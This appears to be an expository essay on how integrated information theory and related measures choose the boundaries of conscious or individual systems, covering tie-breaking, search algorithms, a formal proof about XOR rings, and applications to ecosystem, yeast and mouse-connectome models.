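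$\varphi_s$ can jump because of the way IIT breaks ties between cuts. Suppose the two swapping lamps each copy the other correctly 999 times in 1,000. Under the definitions in Albantakis and colleagues, cutting one link loses 0.997 ibits and cutting both loses 1.993. The loss per connection is the same, so IIT picks the cut with the larger loss, and the pair scores 1.99. Making one lamp perfectly reliable removes the tie. Cutting the remaining noisy link then gives the lowest loss per connection, and the score drops by about half, to 1.00. The noisy ring of six units depends on a similar tie, and making one link very slightly weaker would roughly halve its score too.

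Arkhipov (2022), in *Non-separability of Physical Systems as a Foundation of Consciousness*, proposes a more gradual alternative based on physics. A system is *separable* if the function that describes its state is a product of functions for its parts:

$$f(x_1,x_2,\dots)=f_1(x_1)\,f_{\text{rest}}(x_2,\dots)$$

Arkhipov identifies consciousness with non-separability. In his example of ten variables, variables 3 to 7 form one non-separable group. Under IIT, an analyst would compare this group's score with those of the smaller groups {3,4,5} and {6,7}, and count one complex or two depending on which scores highest. Arkhipov argues that this comparison is unnecessary, because if {3,4,5} could be described separately, the group of five would be separable.

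He also suggests that the amount of consciousness varies continuously and approaches zero as the interactions within a system weaken, so it doesn't vanish suddenly when the last link breaks. But exact non-separability has the same weakness as a strict closure test. Even a faint interaction between two brains could make them one system, and no smaller group inside it would count. The result also depends on the choice of variables. Two particles that attract each other are non-separable when described by their positions, but separable when described by the motion of their centre of mass and their relative motion.

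### Exact ties

Some ties don't affect the boundary. The symmetric ring of four units in *System Integrated Information* has two minimum cuts, both with a score of 0.339. Two possible cause states can also tie and lead to the same $\varphi_s$. The boundary is then clear, although the choice of state could still affect which distinctions count, and therefore the experience.

Ties between overlapping candidates are more serious. The IIT 4.0 rule eliminates the tied sets but leaves their units available to other candidates, so a set can win even though it overlaps with one that scored higher. This fits poorly with the principle of maximal existence, under which the set that exists the most should exclude the others.

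The rule can discard every candidate, as it does in a network of three lamps. Lamps A and C each copy lamp B, and B turns on only if A and C were both on. All three are on now. With C held on, A and B swap states and score 2 ibits, and by symmetry so do B and C. All three together also score 2, because completely cutting off A loses only 2 ibits. Every other set scores zero. The three tied candidates all contain B, so they exclude one another and the search finds no complex. Barrett and colleagues describe IIT as dividing space and time among conscious systems with no gaps, but this tie would leave a gap.

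If A makes an error once in 1,000 steps, the tie breaks. The pair B and C still scores 2, while both candidates that contain A drop to about 1, so B and C form a complex. If C makes the errors instead, A and B form the complex. People sometimes answer worries about ties by saying that real systems are too noisy and irregular for exact equality. That is probably true of brains, but here a very small amount of noise decides which lamps belong to the system.

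The 2014 version of IIT had another problem with ties. To calculate $\Phi$, an analyst needed the most integrated probability distribution that each group of units specified over past and future states. *Computing Integrated Information* (2016) points out that several distributions can tie, and that $\Phi$ can depend on which one the analyst uses. Jake Hanson and Sara Walker later developed an algorithm to calculate every value of $\Phi$ that the 2014 definition allows for a network. They reported that published values had been chosen arbitrarily from several equally valid ones. The valid values often included both zero and a positive number, so the theory couldn't determine whether the network was conscious.

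Their result doesn't automatically apply to IIT 4.0, which replaced the measure and added rules for ties between states and between cuts. Any ties those rules leave unresolved don't affect the search for complexes. Kleiner and Tull (2020) suggest a different repair in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*. They think it may be possible to rewrite the IIT algorithm using category theory, a branch of mathematics that defines objects by their relations to other objects and has standard ways of handling questions of unique existence, but they don't carry this out.

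### Following individuals through time

In a theory dated November 2026, Doubrovinski follows regions of a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule. The main aim is to determine which later regions carry information from an earlier one, and over what range of thresholds the answer stays the same, rather than to select a single best region.

The theory measures information by *Kolmogorov complexity*. $K(x\mid y)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $x$ when given $y$. If $v$ is the content of a region at one step and $v'$ the content of a region at the next, the cost of moving from one to the other is

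$$\max\{K(v'\mid v),\;K(v\mid v')\}$$

where the programs also receive the update rule and the two times. The cost is low if each content nearly determines the other. A chain of regions costs as much as its most expensive step, so its content can change completely over time as long as it changes slowly. In the ancient puzzle of the ship of Theseus, the crew replaces every plank of a ship, one at a time. Each replacement is a small change, so the chain remains cheap.

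Low cost alone isn't enough, since a chain of empty regions is also cheap. Doubrovinski therefore adds interventions. An experimenter replaces the content of the earlier region with every possible alternative and checks what happens later. The earlier region *transmits* to a later one at level $k$ if two conditions hold:

- A program of at most $k$ bits can locate the later region from the rule, the earlier region and its surroundings.
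- For at least three quarters of the replacements, the later content identifies the replacement with at most $k$ further bits.

Two regions are *separated* if, for at least three quarters of the replacements, the later content carries at most $k$ bits of information about the replacement. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but an analyst can check most of these conditions by counting. For example, if eight replacements all lead to the same later content, identifying which one was made takes about 3 bits.

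A *lineage* is a chain of regions that changes slowly and transmits from every earlier region to every later one. To count individuals at a given time, the analyst groups lineages if perturbations can pass between them. A group can later divide into two, and two groups can merge.

This approach can distinguish exact copies. Suppose a grid contains the same pattern in two places, and each cell has a visible layer and an empty hidden layer. Under one rule, nothing ever changes. Under another, the contents of the hidden layer move one cell to the right at every step, which also changes nothing because the layer is empty. Both rules therefore produce identical histories. But if an experimenter writes something in the hidden layer of the left-hand copy, it eventually reaches the right-hand copy under the second rule, so the copies are separated only under the first. Any measure computed only from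 the recorded history, including the autonomy measures of Krakauer and colleagues, would give the same result in both cases.

Knowing which interventions have an effect isn't enough either. Doubrovinski compares a rule that moves a pattern intact with one that reduces each cell to a single bit during the move. For a suitably chosen pattern, both rules produce the same history and the same interventions affect the same regions, so only the amount of information that arrives is different.

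Doubrovinski's main example is the *parity rule*. Each cell on a square grid is 0 or 1. At each step, it becomes 1 if an odd number of its four nearest neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. After two steps, influences that moved in two different directions cancel, because the moves can happen in either order. Only influences that moved twice in the same direction remain, so each cell depends on the four cells two places away. Repeating the argument gives distances of 4, 8, 16 and so on after the same number of steps. A pattern in a square of side $q$ therefore produces four exact copies whenever the number of steps is a power of two and at least $q$.

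Between those times, the four outward-moving squares don't generally look like the original, but each still contains enough information to reconstruct it. From step $q$ onwards, the squares are also separated. A perturbation spreads at most one cell per step, and each square moves away at that speed, so a change to one can never reach another. Doubrovinski's theorem states that these four lineages form one individual at the start and exactly four at every step from $q$ onwards, for every threshold

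$$c \le k < q^2-c'$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants that don't depend on the pattern. The division thus persists over a range of about $q^2$ thresholds, which is the number of bits in the original square. A bigger pattern gives a more robust division. The constants depend on the programming language used to measure complexity, and Doubrovinski doesn't give their size, so the theorem may say nothing about very small patterns.

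The count of four also assumes that the analyst follows these four squares. In numerical tests with a 4-by-4 pattern, sixteen squares of the same size contained the original's information at steps 12 and 20. To find descendants without choosing their shape in advance, Doubrovinski requires them to be connected and close to the smallest possible size. Without the connectedness requirement, a "chimera" made from half of the eastern square and half of the western one would qualify, because it contains all the information and has the right size. Under these conditions, every descendant region overlaps exactly one of the four squares when the step number is a sufficiently large power of two. Doubrovinski conjectures that the full count of individuals is also four, but hasn't proved it.

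The theory allows nested individuals instead of choosing between them. Any region can be a starting region, so parts can have their own descendants inside the descendants of the whole. To mark the more natural scales, Doubrovinski defines a region as *autonomous* if its perturbations reach a later region in full while perturbations of a surrounding collar barely reach that later region. The parity rule treats all regions of the same shape alike, so this test can't favour the original pattern over an arbitrary square. For a 4-by-4 square with a collar one cell wide, the collar contributes nothing to the eastern square at step 8 but 12 bits at step 9. Doubrovinski suggests that a useful example would need a membrane that repairs itself after damage. Proving that the autonomy test selects the region inside such a membrane is still an open problem.

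According to the preprint, an AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text under Doubrovinski's direction. The proofs therefore need independent checking, although the main steps for the parity rule are short enough to follow by hand.

For a near-tie, reporting persistence is better than naming a winner. In the example with scores of 5.0 and 4.9, an analyst could report that the single system leads by only 0.1 and that a slightly weaker link would split it into two. In a related stability result, Doubrovinski proves that relabelling the cells and their states shifts the thresholds by at most a constant, apart from a caveat about the minimum size of descendants. The theorem doesn't cover small changes to the update rule, so two nearly identical systems could still have very different individuals.

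## Searching for the maximum

To apply any policy for choosing among candidates, the analyst first needs their scores. A person can work these out by hand for four lamps, but the number of scores grows so quickly that exact calculation is infeasible even for a network of a few dozen units.

### Counting the work

A network of $n$ units has $2^n-1$ non-empty candidates, if the whole network counts as one. A rule such as IIT's must also search within each candidate for its minimum cut. There are $2^{k-1}-1$ ways to split $k$ units into two parts, so the number of pairs of candidate and cut is

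$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\left(2^{k-1}-1\right)=\frac{3^n+1}{2}-2^n$$

The power of three appears because each unit has three possible places: outside the candidate, in one part, or in the other.

| Units | Candidates | Pairs of candidate and two-part cut | Time at 1,000 pairs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 28,501 | 29 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1.7 billion | 20 days |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 103 trillion | 3,300 years |

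Each extra unit roughly triples the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about six more units.

The more general cuts in IIT 4.0 add far more work. Ten units can be divided into two parts in 511 ways, but into two or more parts in 115,974 ways. The analyst also has to choose which connections to sever for each part, which gives almost 49 million descriptions of cuts for this one candidate, although some of them sever the same connections. The analyst must also compare $2^{10}$ possible previous states and as many next states to find the candidate's cause and effect states. These counts are for only one current state of the network.

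Researchers use PyPhi, an open-source program, to calculate the quantities in IIT. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, puts its practical limit for exact calculation at roughly a dozen units.

### Faster ways to find the minimum cut

Some scores have a structure that makes it unnecessary to try every cut. Let $f(S)$ be the loss when a cut separates the units in $S$ from the rest of the candidate. The function is *submodular* if, for any two sets $S$ and $T$,

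$$f(S)+f(T)\;\ge\; f(S\cup T)+f(S\cap T)$$

A function $f$ is submodular if it has diminishing returns, so that adding a unit to a set raises $f$ at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the first. If $f$ is also symmetric, meaning that a set and its complement have the same value, Queyranne's algorithm finds the minimum exactly.

The algorithm orders the units so that the lowest-value cut separating the last two is the one that isolates the last unit. It records that cut, merges the two units, and repeats. If a minimum cut separates the two units, the recorded cut is also a minimum. If a minimum cut keeps them together, it is still available after the merge. One of the recorded cuts must therefore be a minimum.

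Hidaka and Oizumi showed in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss* (2017) that the mutual information between the two parts is symmetric and submodular. The symmetry is immediate, and the submodularity comes from entropy, since

$$H(S)+H(T)-H(S\cup T)-H(S\cap T)=I(S\setminus T;\,T\setminus S\mid S\cap T)\ge 0$$

The mutual information between the parts is the sum of their entropies minus the entropy of the whole. The entropy of the whole is the same for every cut, so the mutual information has the property too.

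The number of evaluations grows roughly as $n^3$, where $n$ is the number of units in the network. In *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2018) needed 41,699 evaluations for a network of 50 units, which has about 563 trillion two-part cuts. From their timings, they estimate that searching a network of 100 units would take about 197 seconds, compared with $10^{25}$ seconds for trying every cut.

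This mutual information counts correlations between the parts at a single moment as well as influences over time. Later measures are closer to IIT's concept of integration, but they aren't submodular, so the algorithm may miss their minimum. Kitazono and colleagues tested the algorithm on two of these measures in random networks of 14 units, where they could check all 8,191 cuts. For integrated stochastic interaction, it found the minimum every time. For *geometric integrated information*, which removes only the influences between parts over time, it found the minimum in all the ordinary random networks and in 97 per cent of networks made of two unconnected halves.

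In the failed cases, the algorithm's cut had the second or third lowest loss, but it isolated a single unit, while the true minimum cut separated the two halves. The error in the loss was small, and the authors conclude that it would hardly affect estimates of integrated information. It could matter more when choosing a boundary, because the two halves are unconnected. Their true loss is zero, so together they aren't one system, but a small positive loss would let them count as one.

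The algorithm also doesn't fit the way IIT 4.0 chooses its cut. IIT 4.0 applies a size correction, and Kitazono and colleagues point out that the one in IIT 2.0 destroys submodularity even for mutual information. Cuts into more than two parts are possible, but the computation grows as $n^{3(K-1)}$ for $K$ parts.

Random sampling works with any score but is not guaranteed to find the minimum in a limited time. The version in the same study moves from cut to cut, visiting each with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta f(S)}$, so it spends more time on cuts with low loss. Several copies run at once with different values of $\beta$ and exchange positions, which helps a copy that is stuck near a poor solution. In each of 80 networks of 50 units, this method and Queyranne's algorithm chose the same cut, though there were too many cuts to check it against all the others. Sampling took around 300,000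 evaluations to meet its stopping rule. It had usually reached its final answer within the first 10,000, but this could be known only afterwards.

Toker and Sommer use *spectral clustering*, which groups variables by analysing their correlations as a network. They then calculate geometric integrated information only for the cuts that the clustering produces. This greatly reduces the computation, but Kitazono and colleagues warn that the measure behind the clustering may differ significantly from integrated information. If the clustering doesn't produce the minimum cut, the method will miss it.

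### Faster ways to find the candidate

Finding a minimum cut gives the score of one candidate, but there are $2^n-1$ candidates to compare. Queyranne's algorithm can't find the best one, because that search isn't a submodular problem. *Efficient search for informational cores in complex systems* (Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi, 2020) shows how to find it for some scores by repeatedly dividing the network at its minimum cut.

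Their method requires that the loss under a cut never falls when someone adds units to either side. Suppose the minimum cut of the whole network separates it into $L$ and $R$. A smaller candidate with units on both sides has at most as much to lose under this cut as the whole network does, so it can't score higher than the whole. Any candidate that does score higher must lie entirely within $L$ or entirely within $R$. The method then divides $L$ and $R$ in the same way, and continues until only single units are left. This takes $n-1$ minimum-cut searches. (The score itself isn't monotone, because a candidate's minimum cut can change when it gains a unit.)

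Taguchi, Kitazono and colleagues (2025), in *Association of Bidirectional Network Cores in the Brain with Perceptual Awareness*, apply the method to networks whose connections are one-way and vary in strength. The loss from a cut is the total strength of the severed connections in whichever direction has the smaller total. A set is a *core* if the loss from its minimum cut is positive and greater than the minimum-cut loss of every larger set containing it.

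Suppose A, B and C are all linked to one another, as are D, E and F, and one link joins C to D. Every link runs in both directions, with a strength of 1 each way. The whole network scores 1 because its minimum cut severs only the link between C and D. Each group of three scores 2 because isolating any of its units severs two links each way. Dividing the groups further leaves pairs that score 1. The cores are therefore the two groups of three and the whole network, and five searches are enough to find them among the 57 possible groups of two or more units. Taguchi and colleagues report that methods based on each unit's own links would pick out nearly the entire network as the central core in a case like this.

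Cores can contain other cores, so this definition is less strict than IIT's exclusion postulate. *Exploring complex and integrated information during sleep* keeps only sets that score higher than both the sets inside them and the sets that contain them, which would leave the two groups of three.

The search is exact for connection strengths and for mutual information, where it can handle several hundred units, but the argument for exactness doesn't work for $\varphi_s$. In the four-lamp example, the pair of lamps 1 and 2 loses 2 ibits when a two-way cut separates them. If the coin-toss lamp 3 joins either side, the loss falls to 1 ibit, because the candidate's next state is half as certain. Since adding a unit can lower the loss, a candidate with units on both sides of the minimum cut might score higher than the whole network, and the search would miss it.

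In *Estimations of Integrated Information Based on Algorithmic Complexity and Dynamic Querying*, Hernández-Espinosa, Zenil and colleagues (2019) try to avoid much of the calculation. They reason that some parts of an integrated system can be used to describe others, so a short program should be able to reproduce the system's behaviour. Their method perturbs the system, collects its responses and looks for simple rules that generate them. It then uses these rules to guide its estimate of integrated information.

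The result is only a bound or an estimate, partly because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Compression can show that a description needs at most a certain number of bits, but it can't rule out a shorter one. This is a particular problem for choosing boundaries, because one wrong comparison can change which candidate wins. For example, two candidates with upper bounds of 100 and 90 bits could have true values of 70 and 85, which would reverse their order.

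Kitazono and colleagues also suggest searching for the best candidate by random sampling. Each sampled candidate would need its own minimum-cut search, so errors could come from either search.

### Enlarging a candidate one unit at a time

The enlargement procedure in the 2014 preprint by Krakauer and colleagues is much cheaper than a full search, since it tries at most $n-1$ additions at each step. But the result depends on where it starts. With the four lamps, where 1 and 2 swap states, 3 is a coin toss and 4 keeps its state, adding whichever lamp raises $A^*$ the most gives these results:

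| Start | What happens | Result | $A^*$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No single addition raises the score | {4} | 1 |
| 1 | Adding 2 raises it from 0 to 2, then adding 4 raises it to 3 | {1,2,4} | 3 |
| 3 | Adding 4 raises it from 0 to 1, then nothing helps | {3,4} | 1 |

Starting from lamp 2 gives the same result as starting from lamp 1. If the procedure starts from lamp 3 or lamp 4, it never finds the swapping pair, because adding just one lamp of the pair brings no gain. Starting from lamp 3 also leaves a useless coin toss in the result, because the procedure never removes lamps.

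An analyst could try several starting points, allow removals, and test pairs of additions. From lamp 4, adding lamps 1 and 2 together raises the score from 1 bit to 3. Larger systems may require adding three or more elements at once, and as that number grows, the search takes nearly as much computation as a full one. A better search also can't fix the score, because the highest possible $A^*$ here is 3 bits, and even a perfect search would return a set that combines the swapping pair with the unrelated lamp 4.

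### A proof for rings of every size

Mathematicians can sometimes identify the winning candidate without calculating all the scores. Mayeux studies a ring of $N$ on-off units in which each unit takes the exclusive-or of its own state and those of its next two neighbours clockwise. It turns on if an odd number of the three are on. If $N$ is at least 8 and not divisible by 3, the whole ring is a complex in every state. Its $\varphi_s$ is at least 4 ibits, and every smaller candidate within it scores below 4. (The theorem as printed has "greater than 4" for the whole ring, but the proof gives "at least 4", which is enough.)

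Under the exclusive-or rule, a unit becomes equally likely to turn on or off if a cut replaces even one of its inputs from its neighbours with noise. Its probability of reaching the predicted state drops from 1 to one half, a loss of 1 ibit, however many of its inputs the cut severs. When the whole ring is the candidate, the loss under a cut, in ibits, therefore equals the number of units that lose an input.

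The minimum cut is the one with the lowest loss per possible connection. Mayeux describes a cut into three arcs that affects at most four units and has a lower loss per possible connection than any cut affecting one, two or three units. The minimum cut must therefore affect at least four units, so $\varphi_s$ is at least 4.

A smaller candidate leaves at least one unit out, and this gap weakens it. The theory holds the missing unit fixed as background, so the unit just before the gap has no input from it to lose. An arc that ends at the gap can then be cut off from its inputs at a cost of only 1 ibit. If the candidate has $s$ units and this cut divides it in half, or as nearly as possible, the cut could have severed at least $(s^2-1)/4$ connections. No cut of $s$ units can sever more than $s(s-1)$ connections, so

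$$\varphi_s \;\le\; s(s-1)\cdot\frac{4}{s^2-1} \;=\; \frac{4s}{s+1} \;<\; 4$$

If $N$ isn't divisible by 3, each state has exactly one possible predecessor. In a ring of nine units, both the repeating pattern on, on, off and the all-off state lead to the all-off state, so its predecessor is ambiguous.

Enumeration would have to be repeated for each $N$, and a ring of 40 units already has more than a trillion candidates. The proof works for every permitted $N$. Mayeux had AI systems write much of the detailed proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program checks each logical step. The proof that the ring is a complex takes about 7,200 lines. Lean checks the proof against a formal version of IIT 4.0's definitions, so readers still have to trust that this version matches the published theory.

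Small examples still helped suggest what to prove, but they could also be misleading. Mayeux reports that very different kinds of networks can look almost the same at sizes a computer can handle. Some early calculations considered only cuts that affected a limited number of units, so they missed the true minimum when it came from a cut that affected more units.

The inequality guarantees that the whole ring leads by at least $4/N$ ibits, which is 0.5 for eight units and 0.1 for forty, though the actual lead could be larger. With all forty units on, the ring's $\Phi$, which IIT uses to measure how much consciousness a complex has, is at least $1.8\times10^{46}$. Whether the theory assigns this value to the whole ring may therefore depend on a lead of only a fraction of an ibit.

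The ring is a special case because its units are identical and free of noise, and the comparison includes nothing outside it. The theorem doesn't show that the ring would remain a complex if it were connected to other units, because the ring and those units could together form larger candidates. In networks with other rules, the loss from cutting an input usually depends on the state of the other inputs, so the counting argument doesn't directly apply.

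The ring also shows how the shortcuts can fail. If all its states are equally likely, the current state of any single unit or pair of units gives no information about its own next state, so a search that adds one unit at a time stops immediately with an $A^*$ of zero. The whole ring, however, predicts its next state perfectly and has an $A^*$ of $N$ bits. A network of connection strengths would also fail if an analyst estimated each strength from one pair of units and one previous step. Any two of a unit's three inputs give no information about its next state without the third, so every estimated strength would be zero.

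### Boundaries that nobody can compute

A brain has too many candidates for anyone to search them all, but one of them may still have the highest score. In a finite network with fixed transition probabilities, every candidate has a definite $\varphi_s$, and a program that tried all the cuts would eventually compute it, even if that took longer than the age of the universe. Even an uncomputable quantity such as Kolmogorov complexity has a definite value for every object.

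IIT uses the maximum to define a conscious system, and a definition doesn't have to include a practical way of finding what it describes. Albantakis and colleagues assume that the world exists independently of anyone's experience, and that the amount and quality of a system's existence can't depend on an observer. On that view, limits on computing power can't change where a boundary lies.

They also hold that we should establish what exists physically by observing and manipulating it. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the boundary being unknown, because the manipulations give the transition probabilities and the boundary follows mathematically from those. If each neuron responds directly to only a few others, experimenters could in principle test the neurons one at a time and learn all the transition probabilities long before anyone could find the maximum.

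Using a substitute score makes IIT harder to test. If the score puts a boundary in the wrong place, the fault may lie with IIT or with the substitute. Researchers can compare the substitute with IIT's own score in networks of ten units, but agreement there doesn't guarantee agreement in a network of thousands. A proof like Mayeux's needs no substitute, but so far it applies to a system that nobody has independent reason to think is conscious.

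An impractical search is a more direct problem for a theory meant to help people find individuals. Krakauer and colleagues want a procedure that would work on an unfamiliar planet. If no visitor could carry it out, the procedure would fail at its purpose, even if the boundaries it defined were real. Bourrat's account goes further and makes individuality depend partly on which descriptions investigators can use, so a grouping that no investigator could ever find or use would not count as an individual.

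## What the rules found when they were run

Researchers have run several of these rules, even though an exact search takes a lot of computation. They used networks small enough to search completely, sampled some of the candidates, or replaced the theory's own score with a simpler one. Maximizing a score produces a top candidate whether or not a real system is there, so each result needs some support from outside the score.

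### Groups of species in a simulated ecosystem

Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, applied the information theory of individuality to Tangled Nature, a computer model of evolution. They wanted to find out whether natural selection can come to act on groups of species even though only single organisms reproduce. In the model, a species is a string of ten binary genes, which allows 1,024 species. At each step the program picks an organism at random and kills it with probability 0.2. It then picks another, which reproduces with probability

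$$p_{\text{off}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-H_i}},\qquad H_i=\frac{k}{N}\sum_j J_{ij}\,n_j-\mu N$$

Here $n_j$ is the population of species $j$, $N$ is the total population, and $J_{ij}$ is the effect of species $j$ on species $i$. The program draws these effects at random between −1 and 1 and allows only a quarter of the possible interactions. The constants $k$ and $\mu$ set the strength of the interactions and the penalty for crowding. Each gene of the offspring can mutate, and any mutation puts the offspring in a different species. None of these rules refers to groups.

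At low mutation rates, a few species keep steady populations for long periods, until a disruptive mutant appears and a different set takes over. Above a rate of about 0.05, no stable populations form.

Rajpal and colleagues scored groups of 1 to 15 species by their autonomy, $A^*$, divided by the number of species in the group. For each mutation rate, they ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations, and they report scoring 10,000 combinations per group size. That is a tiny sample of the roughly 1.6 quadrillion possible groups of six, but most species are absent at any given time, and the sampling started with the most populous ones. Because the distribution of populations changes over time, they measured prediction across runs, using all 10,000 simulations to estimate how well a group's populations at a given generation predicted its populations one generation later.

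| Mutation rate | Group size with the highest score per species |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 | 5 to 6 |
| 0.04 | 3 |
| 0.042 and 0.045 | 1 |

The advantage of groups over single species was clearest at the lowest rates and had flattened out by a rate of 0.03. The scores are averages over many groups of the same size, so the study identifies the best-scoring size but doesn't identify a particular set of species as an individual.

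This result depends heavily on dividing by size. $A^*$ can't fall when a species joins a group, so without the division the largest groups tried should score highest at every mutation rate. Rajpal and colleagues give another reason for dividing: estimates of mutual information tend to be too high when they involve many variables. With 10,000 runs this bias should be small, about 0.016 bits for 15 unrelated species under the Gaussian method they used, so the division mainly offsets the growth of $A^*$ itself.

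The finding that groups score higher than single species is still informative after dividing by the number of species. A group's $A^*$ per species exceeds its members' average $A^*$ only if the group predicts more about its own future than its members' separate predictions add up to. This is the whole-minus-sum test, applied to a cut that separates every species from every other. Independent species would have the same score per species at every group size.

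The choice of 5 or 6 over larger groups is less secure because it depends on how $A^*$ is adjusted for group size. Suppose groups of 6 have an average $A^*$ of 6 bits and groups of 12 have 10 bits. Dividing by size gives 1 bit for the smaller groups and 0.83 for the larger ones, so the smaller groups score higher. Dividing by the square root of size gives 2.4 and 2.9, so the larger groups score higher. The study's methods section describes an individual as a set whose predictions get worse with any addition, but adding members can lower the $A^*$ score only after some such division.

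As a check, Rajpal and colleagues ran a neutral version of the model, in which all species affect one another equally, and found no organization beyond groups of two. In the full model, the high-scoring groups of six had strongly asymmetric interactions with a marked predator-prey pattern, which faded at the mutation rates where the groups lost their advantage. Since the researchers know every interaction in the model, these results support the claim that the score responds to how species affect one another. They aren't direct evidence that selection acted on the groups, because the comparison included no separate measurement of selection.

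The study also calculated integrated information using $\Phi^R$, the whole-minus-sum score corrected for redundancy. It did so only for a single species paired with the total population of all the others, so it did not compare groups on this measure. $\Phi^R$ was positive at all the mutation rates and peaked near 0.042, where the ecosystem spends about as much time reorganizing as it does in stable periods. The information that the surroundings add about a species' next state, $nC$, also peaked in this region. In the table, single species have the highest $A^*$ per species at 0.042 and 0.045, around the same rates at which they are most strongly tied to the rest of the ecosystem. The 2014 preprint by Krakauer and colleagues recommends looking for high autonomy together with low $nC$, but an analyst who did so would have no clear best choice at those rates.

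Related measures exist for real organisms. In *Community First Theory*, Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi (2026) tracked 105 single-celled *Tetrahymena*, but they took each cell's boundary as given and sorted the cells by how they related to their neighbours.

### Proteins in a model of the yeast cell cycle

Marshall and colleagues studied a much smaller system, so they could score every candidate. Their model of the yeast cell cycle has nine proteins, each present or absent, which activate or inhibit one another. At the next step, a protein is present if its combined input is above a threshold, absent if the input is below it, and unchanged if the two are equal. From the right starting state, the network passes through nine states that follow the phases of cell division and then stays in the last one. Of the 512 possible starting states, 378 eventually lead to that final state.

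One protein, called SK, sends signals to the others but receives none, so it can't belong to any integrated set. The other eight form 255 possible sets. Marshall and colleagues calculated $\Phi$ for all of them in the network's final state, using the 2014 version of integrated information theory and an approximation built into the PyPhi software. Only five sets had a positive value, and the study reports three of these as local maxima:

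| Set of proteins | $\Phi$ |
|---|---|
| All eight | 0.431 |
| Cdc2/13, Ste9 and Rum1 | 0.090 |
| All except PP and Slp1 | 0.001 |

The set of three proteins is contained in the set of six, which is contained in the set of eight. IIT's exclusion postulate would therefore keep only the set of eight. The set of six scores lower than one of its subsets and one of its supersets, so it counts as a local maximum only if the analyst limits the comparison to sets that differ from it by one protein.

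A different kind of analysis gives some support to the small set of three. The researchers held each protein in turn at its final value and counted how many starting states then led to the normal end of the cycle. Holding Cdc2/13, Ste9 or Rum1 increased the number, holding SK made no difference, and holding any other protein reduced it. The three that increased it are the three in the second row of the table, and a random set of three from the eight proteins would have a 1 in 56 chance of matching. However, earlier research had found a "control kernel" of four proteins that brings every starting state to the normal end when all four are held at their final values. That set is not among the three maxima. Both analyses also use the same model, so their agreement doesn't confirm anything about a living yeast cell. Marshall and colleagues predict that disabling all three genes in real yeast would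 have an effect greater than the sum of the separate effects.

The boundary around all eight proteins was stable during the cycle. The set was a local maximum in eight of the nine states. The theory gives no value in the remaining state, because only SK could have produced that state. The boundary can move outside the normal cycle. When only SK is active, the single local maximum is a set of six proteins that excludes Rum1 and Wee1.

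A second network goes through the same normal cycle but has a different boundary. It is the model's "backbone", which other researchers had already found, and it is the smallest set of connections that still produces the nine states in the right order. The backbone as a whole has a $\Phi$ of zero. Its largest integrated set contains six proteins and is a local maximum in only three of the eight states. A score calculated from a recording of the normal cycle, such as $A^*$, would be identical for the two networks, so it couldn't detect this difference. It is unclear whether the difference matters biologically. The extra connections in the full model make the cycle more robust by letting more starting states recover to the normal sequence, and Marshall and colleagues take the stable boundary as a sign of autonomy.

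I find the eight-protein result less informative than it first looks. The search excluded only SK, and IIT excludes any element that, like SK, gets no feedback from the rest of its network. The model contains no membrane, no other parts of the cell and no second cell, so the search did not test whether the rule can separate a yeast cell from its surroundings. Marshall and colleagues recognize this and suggest adding such parts to the model. They note that the cell membrane might lie outside the boundary, as a helpful background condition.

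The published 0.09 bits for the set of three proteins is also not the only value of $\Phi$ that the 2014 definition allows. Hanson and Walker applied an algorithm that lists all the allowed values, and *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* reports 244 equally valid ones between 0.00 and 0.83 bits. At zero the three proteins aren't a system at all, while 0.83 is almost twice the published value for all eight, which probably isn't unique either.

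The yeast search treats single proteins as its units, but a rule can also use larger ones. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* groups elements into "black boxes", each treated as one unit with an input and an output. In an example made of logic elements, $\Phi$ has local maxima at three scales: 0.453 for the smallest elements, 0.080 for boxes averaging 2.75 elements, and 2.333 for boxes of 11. A search limited to the smallest elements would therefore miss the highest-scoring system. Each of the three scales corresponds to a recognizable type of logical operation, and at the largest, each box outputs the majority state of its inputs. The vast majority of other groupings score zero.

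### Regions of a mouse brain

A brain is too large to compute $\Phi$ for, so Kitazono, Aoki and Oizumi (2022), in *Bidirectionally connected cores in a mouse connectome*, used the same simpler score as Taguchi and colleagues. A set's score is the total strength of the connections severed by its minimum cut, counted in the weaker direction. Any set containing a region that only sends or only receives signals scores zero.

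The data came from a connectome, a map of the connections in a brain. Researchers made it by injecting a fluorescent label into mouse brains and following the nerve fibres that carried it. *Assortative mixing in micro-architecturally annotated brain connectomes* reports that the map was made from 469 injections and gives the strength and direction of each connection among 213 regions. The map covers the cerebellum and brainstem as well as the cortex.

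The exact search from the previous section returned a nested series of cores, each more strongly connected than the larger core around it. The strongest cores contained regions of the isocortex (the layered outer part of the brain) and the thalamus, which exchanges signals with it, along with a thin sheet of neurons called the claustrum. They didn't contain the cerebellum.

This boundary has better outside support than the ones in the ecosystem and yeast models. Before anyone ran the search, there was already clinical evidence that damage to the cerebellum has little effect on conscious experience, despite its many neurons and dense connections to the rest of the brain. Kitazono and colleagues also tested whether an easier method would have given the same answer. When they ignored the direction of the connections, the cores included various regions that don't contribute directly to consciousness.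 A standard method called s-core decomposition, which repeatedly removes the regions with the weakest total connections, also failed to match the regions linked to consciousness. The strongest cores weren't simply the regions with the most connections.

The comparison supports two-way connection as the feature to look for, but it doesn't single out IIT, because many theories of consciousness expect two-way processing to be essential, as Kitazono and colleagues note. Researchers still dispute which parts of the cortex are necessary for consciousness, so the known facts can confirm only the coarse outline. Because no region in this map has purely one-way connections to the rest, the cerebellum's exclusion from the strong cores is a matter of degree, and the boundary of consciousness depends on which core in the series the analyst chooses.

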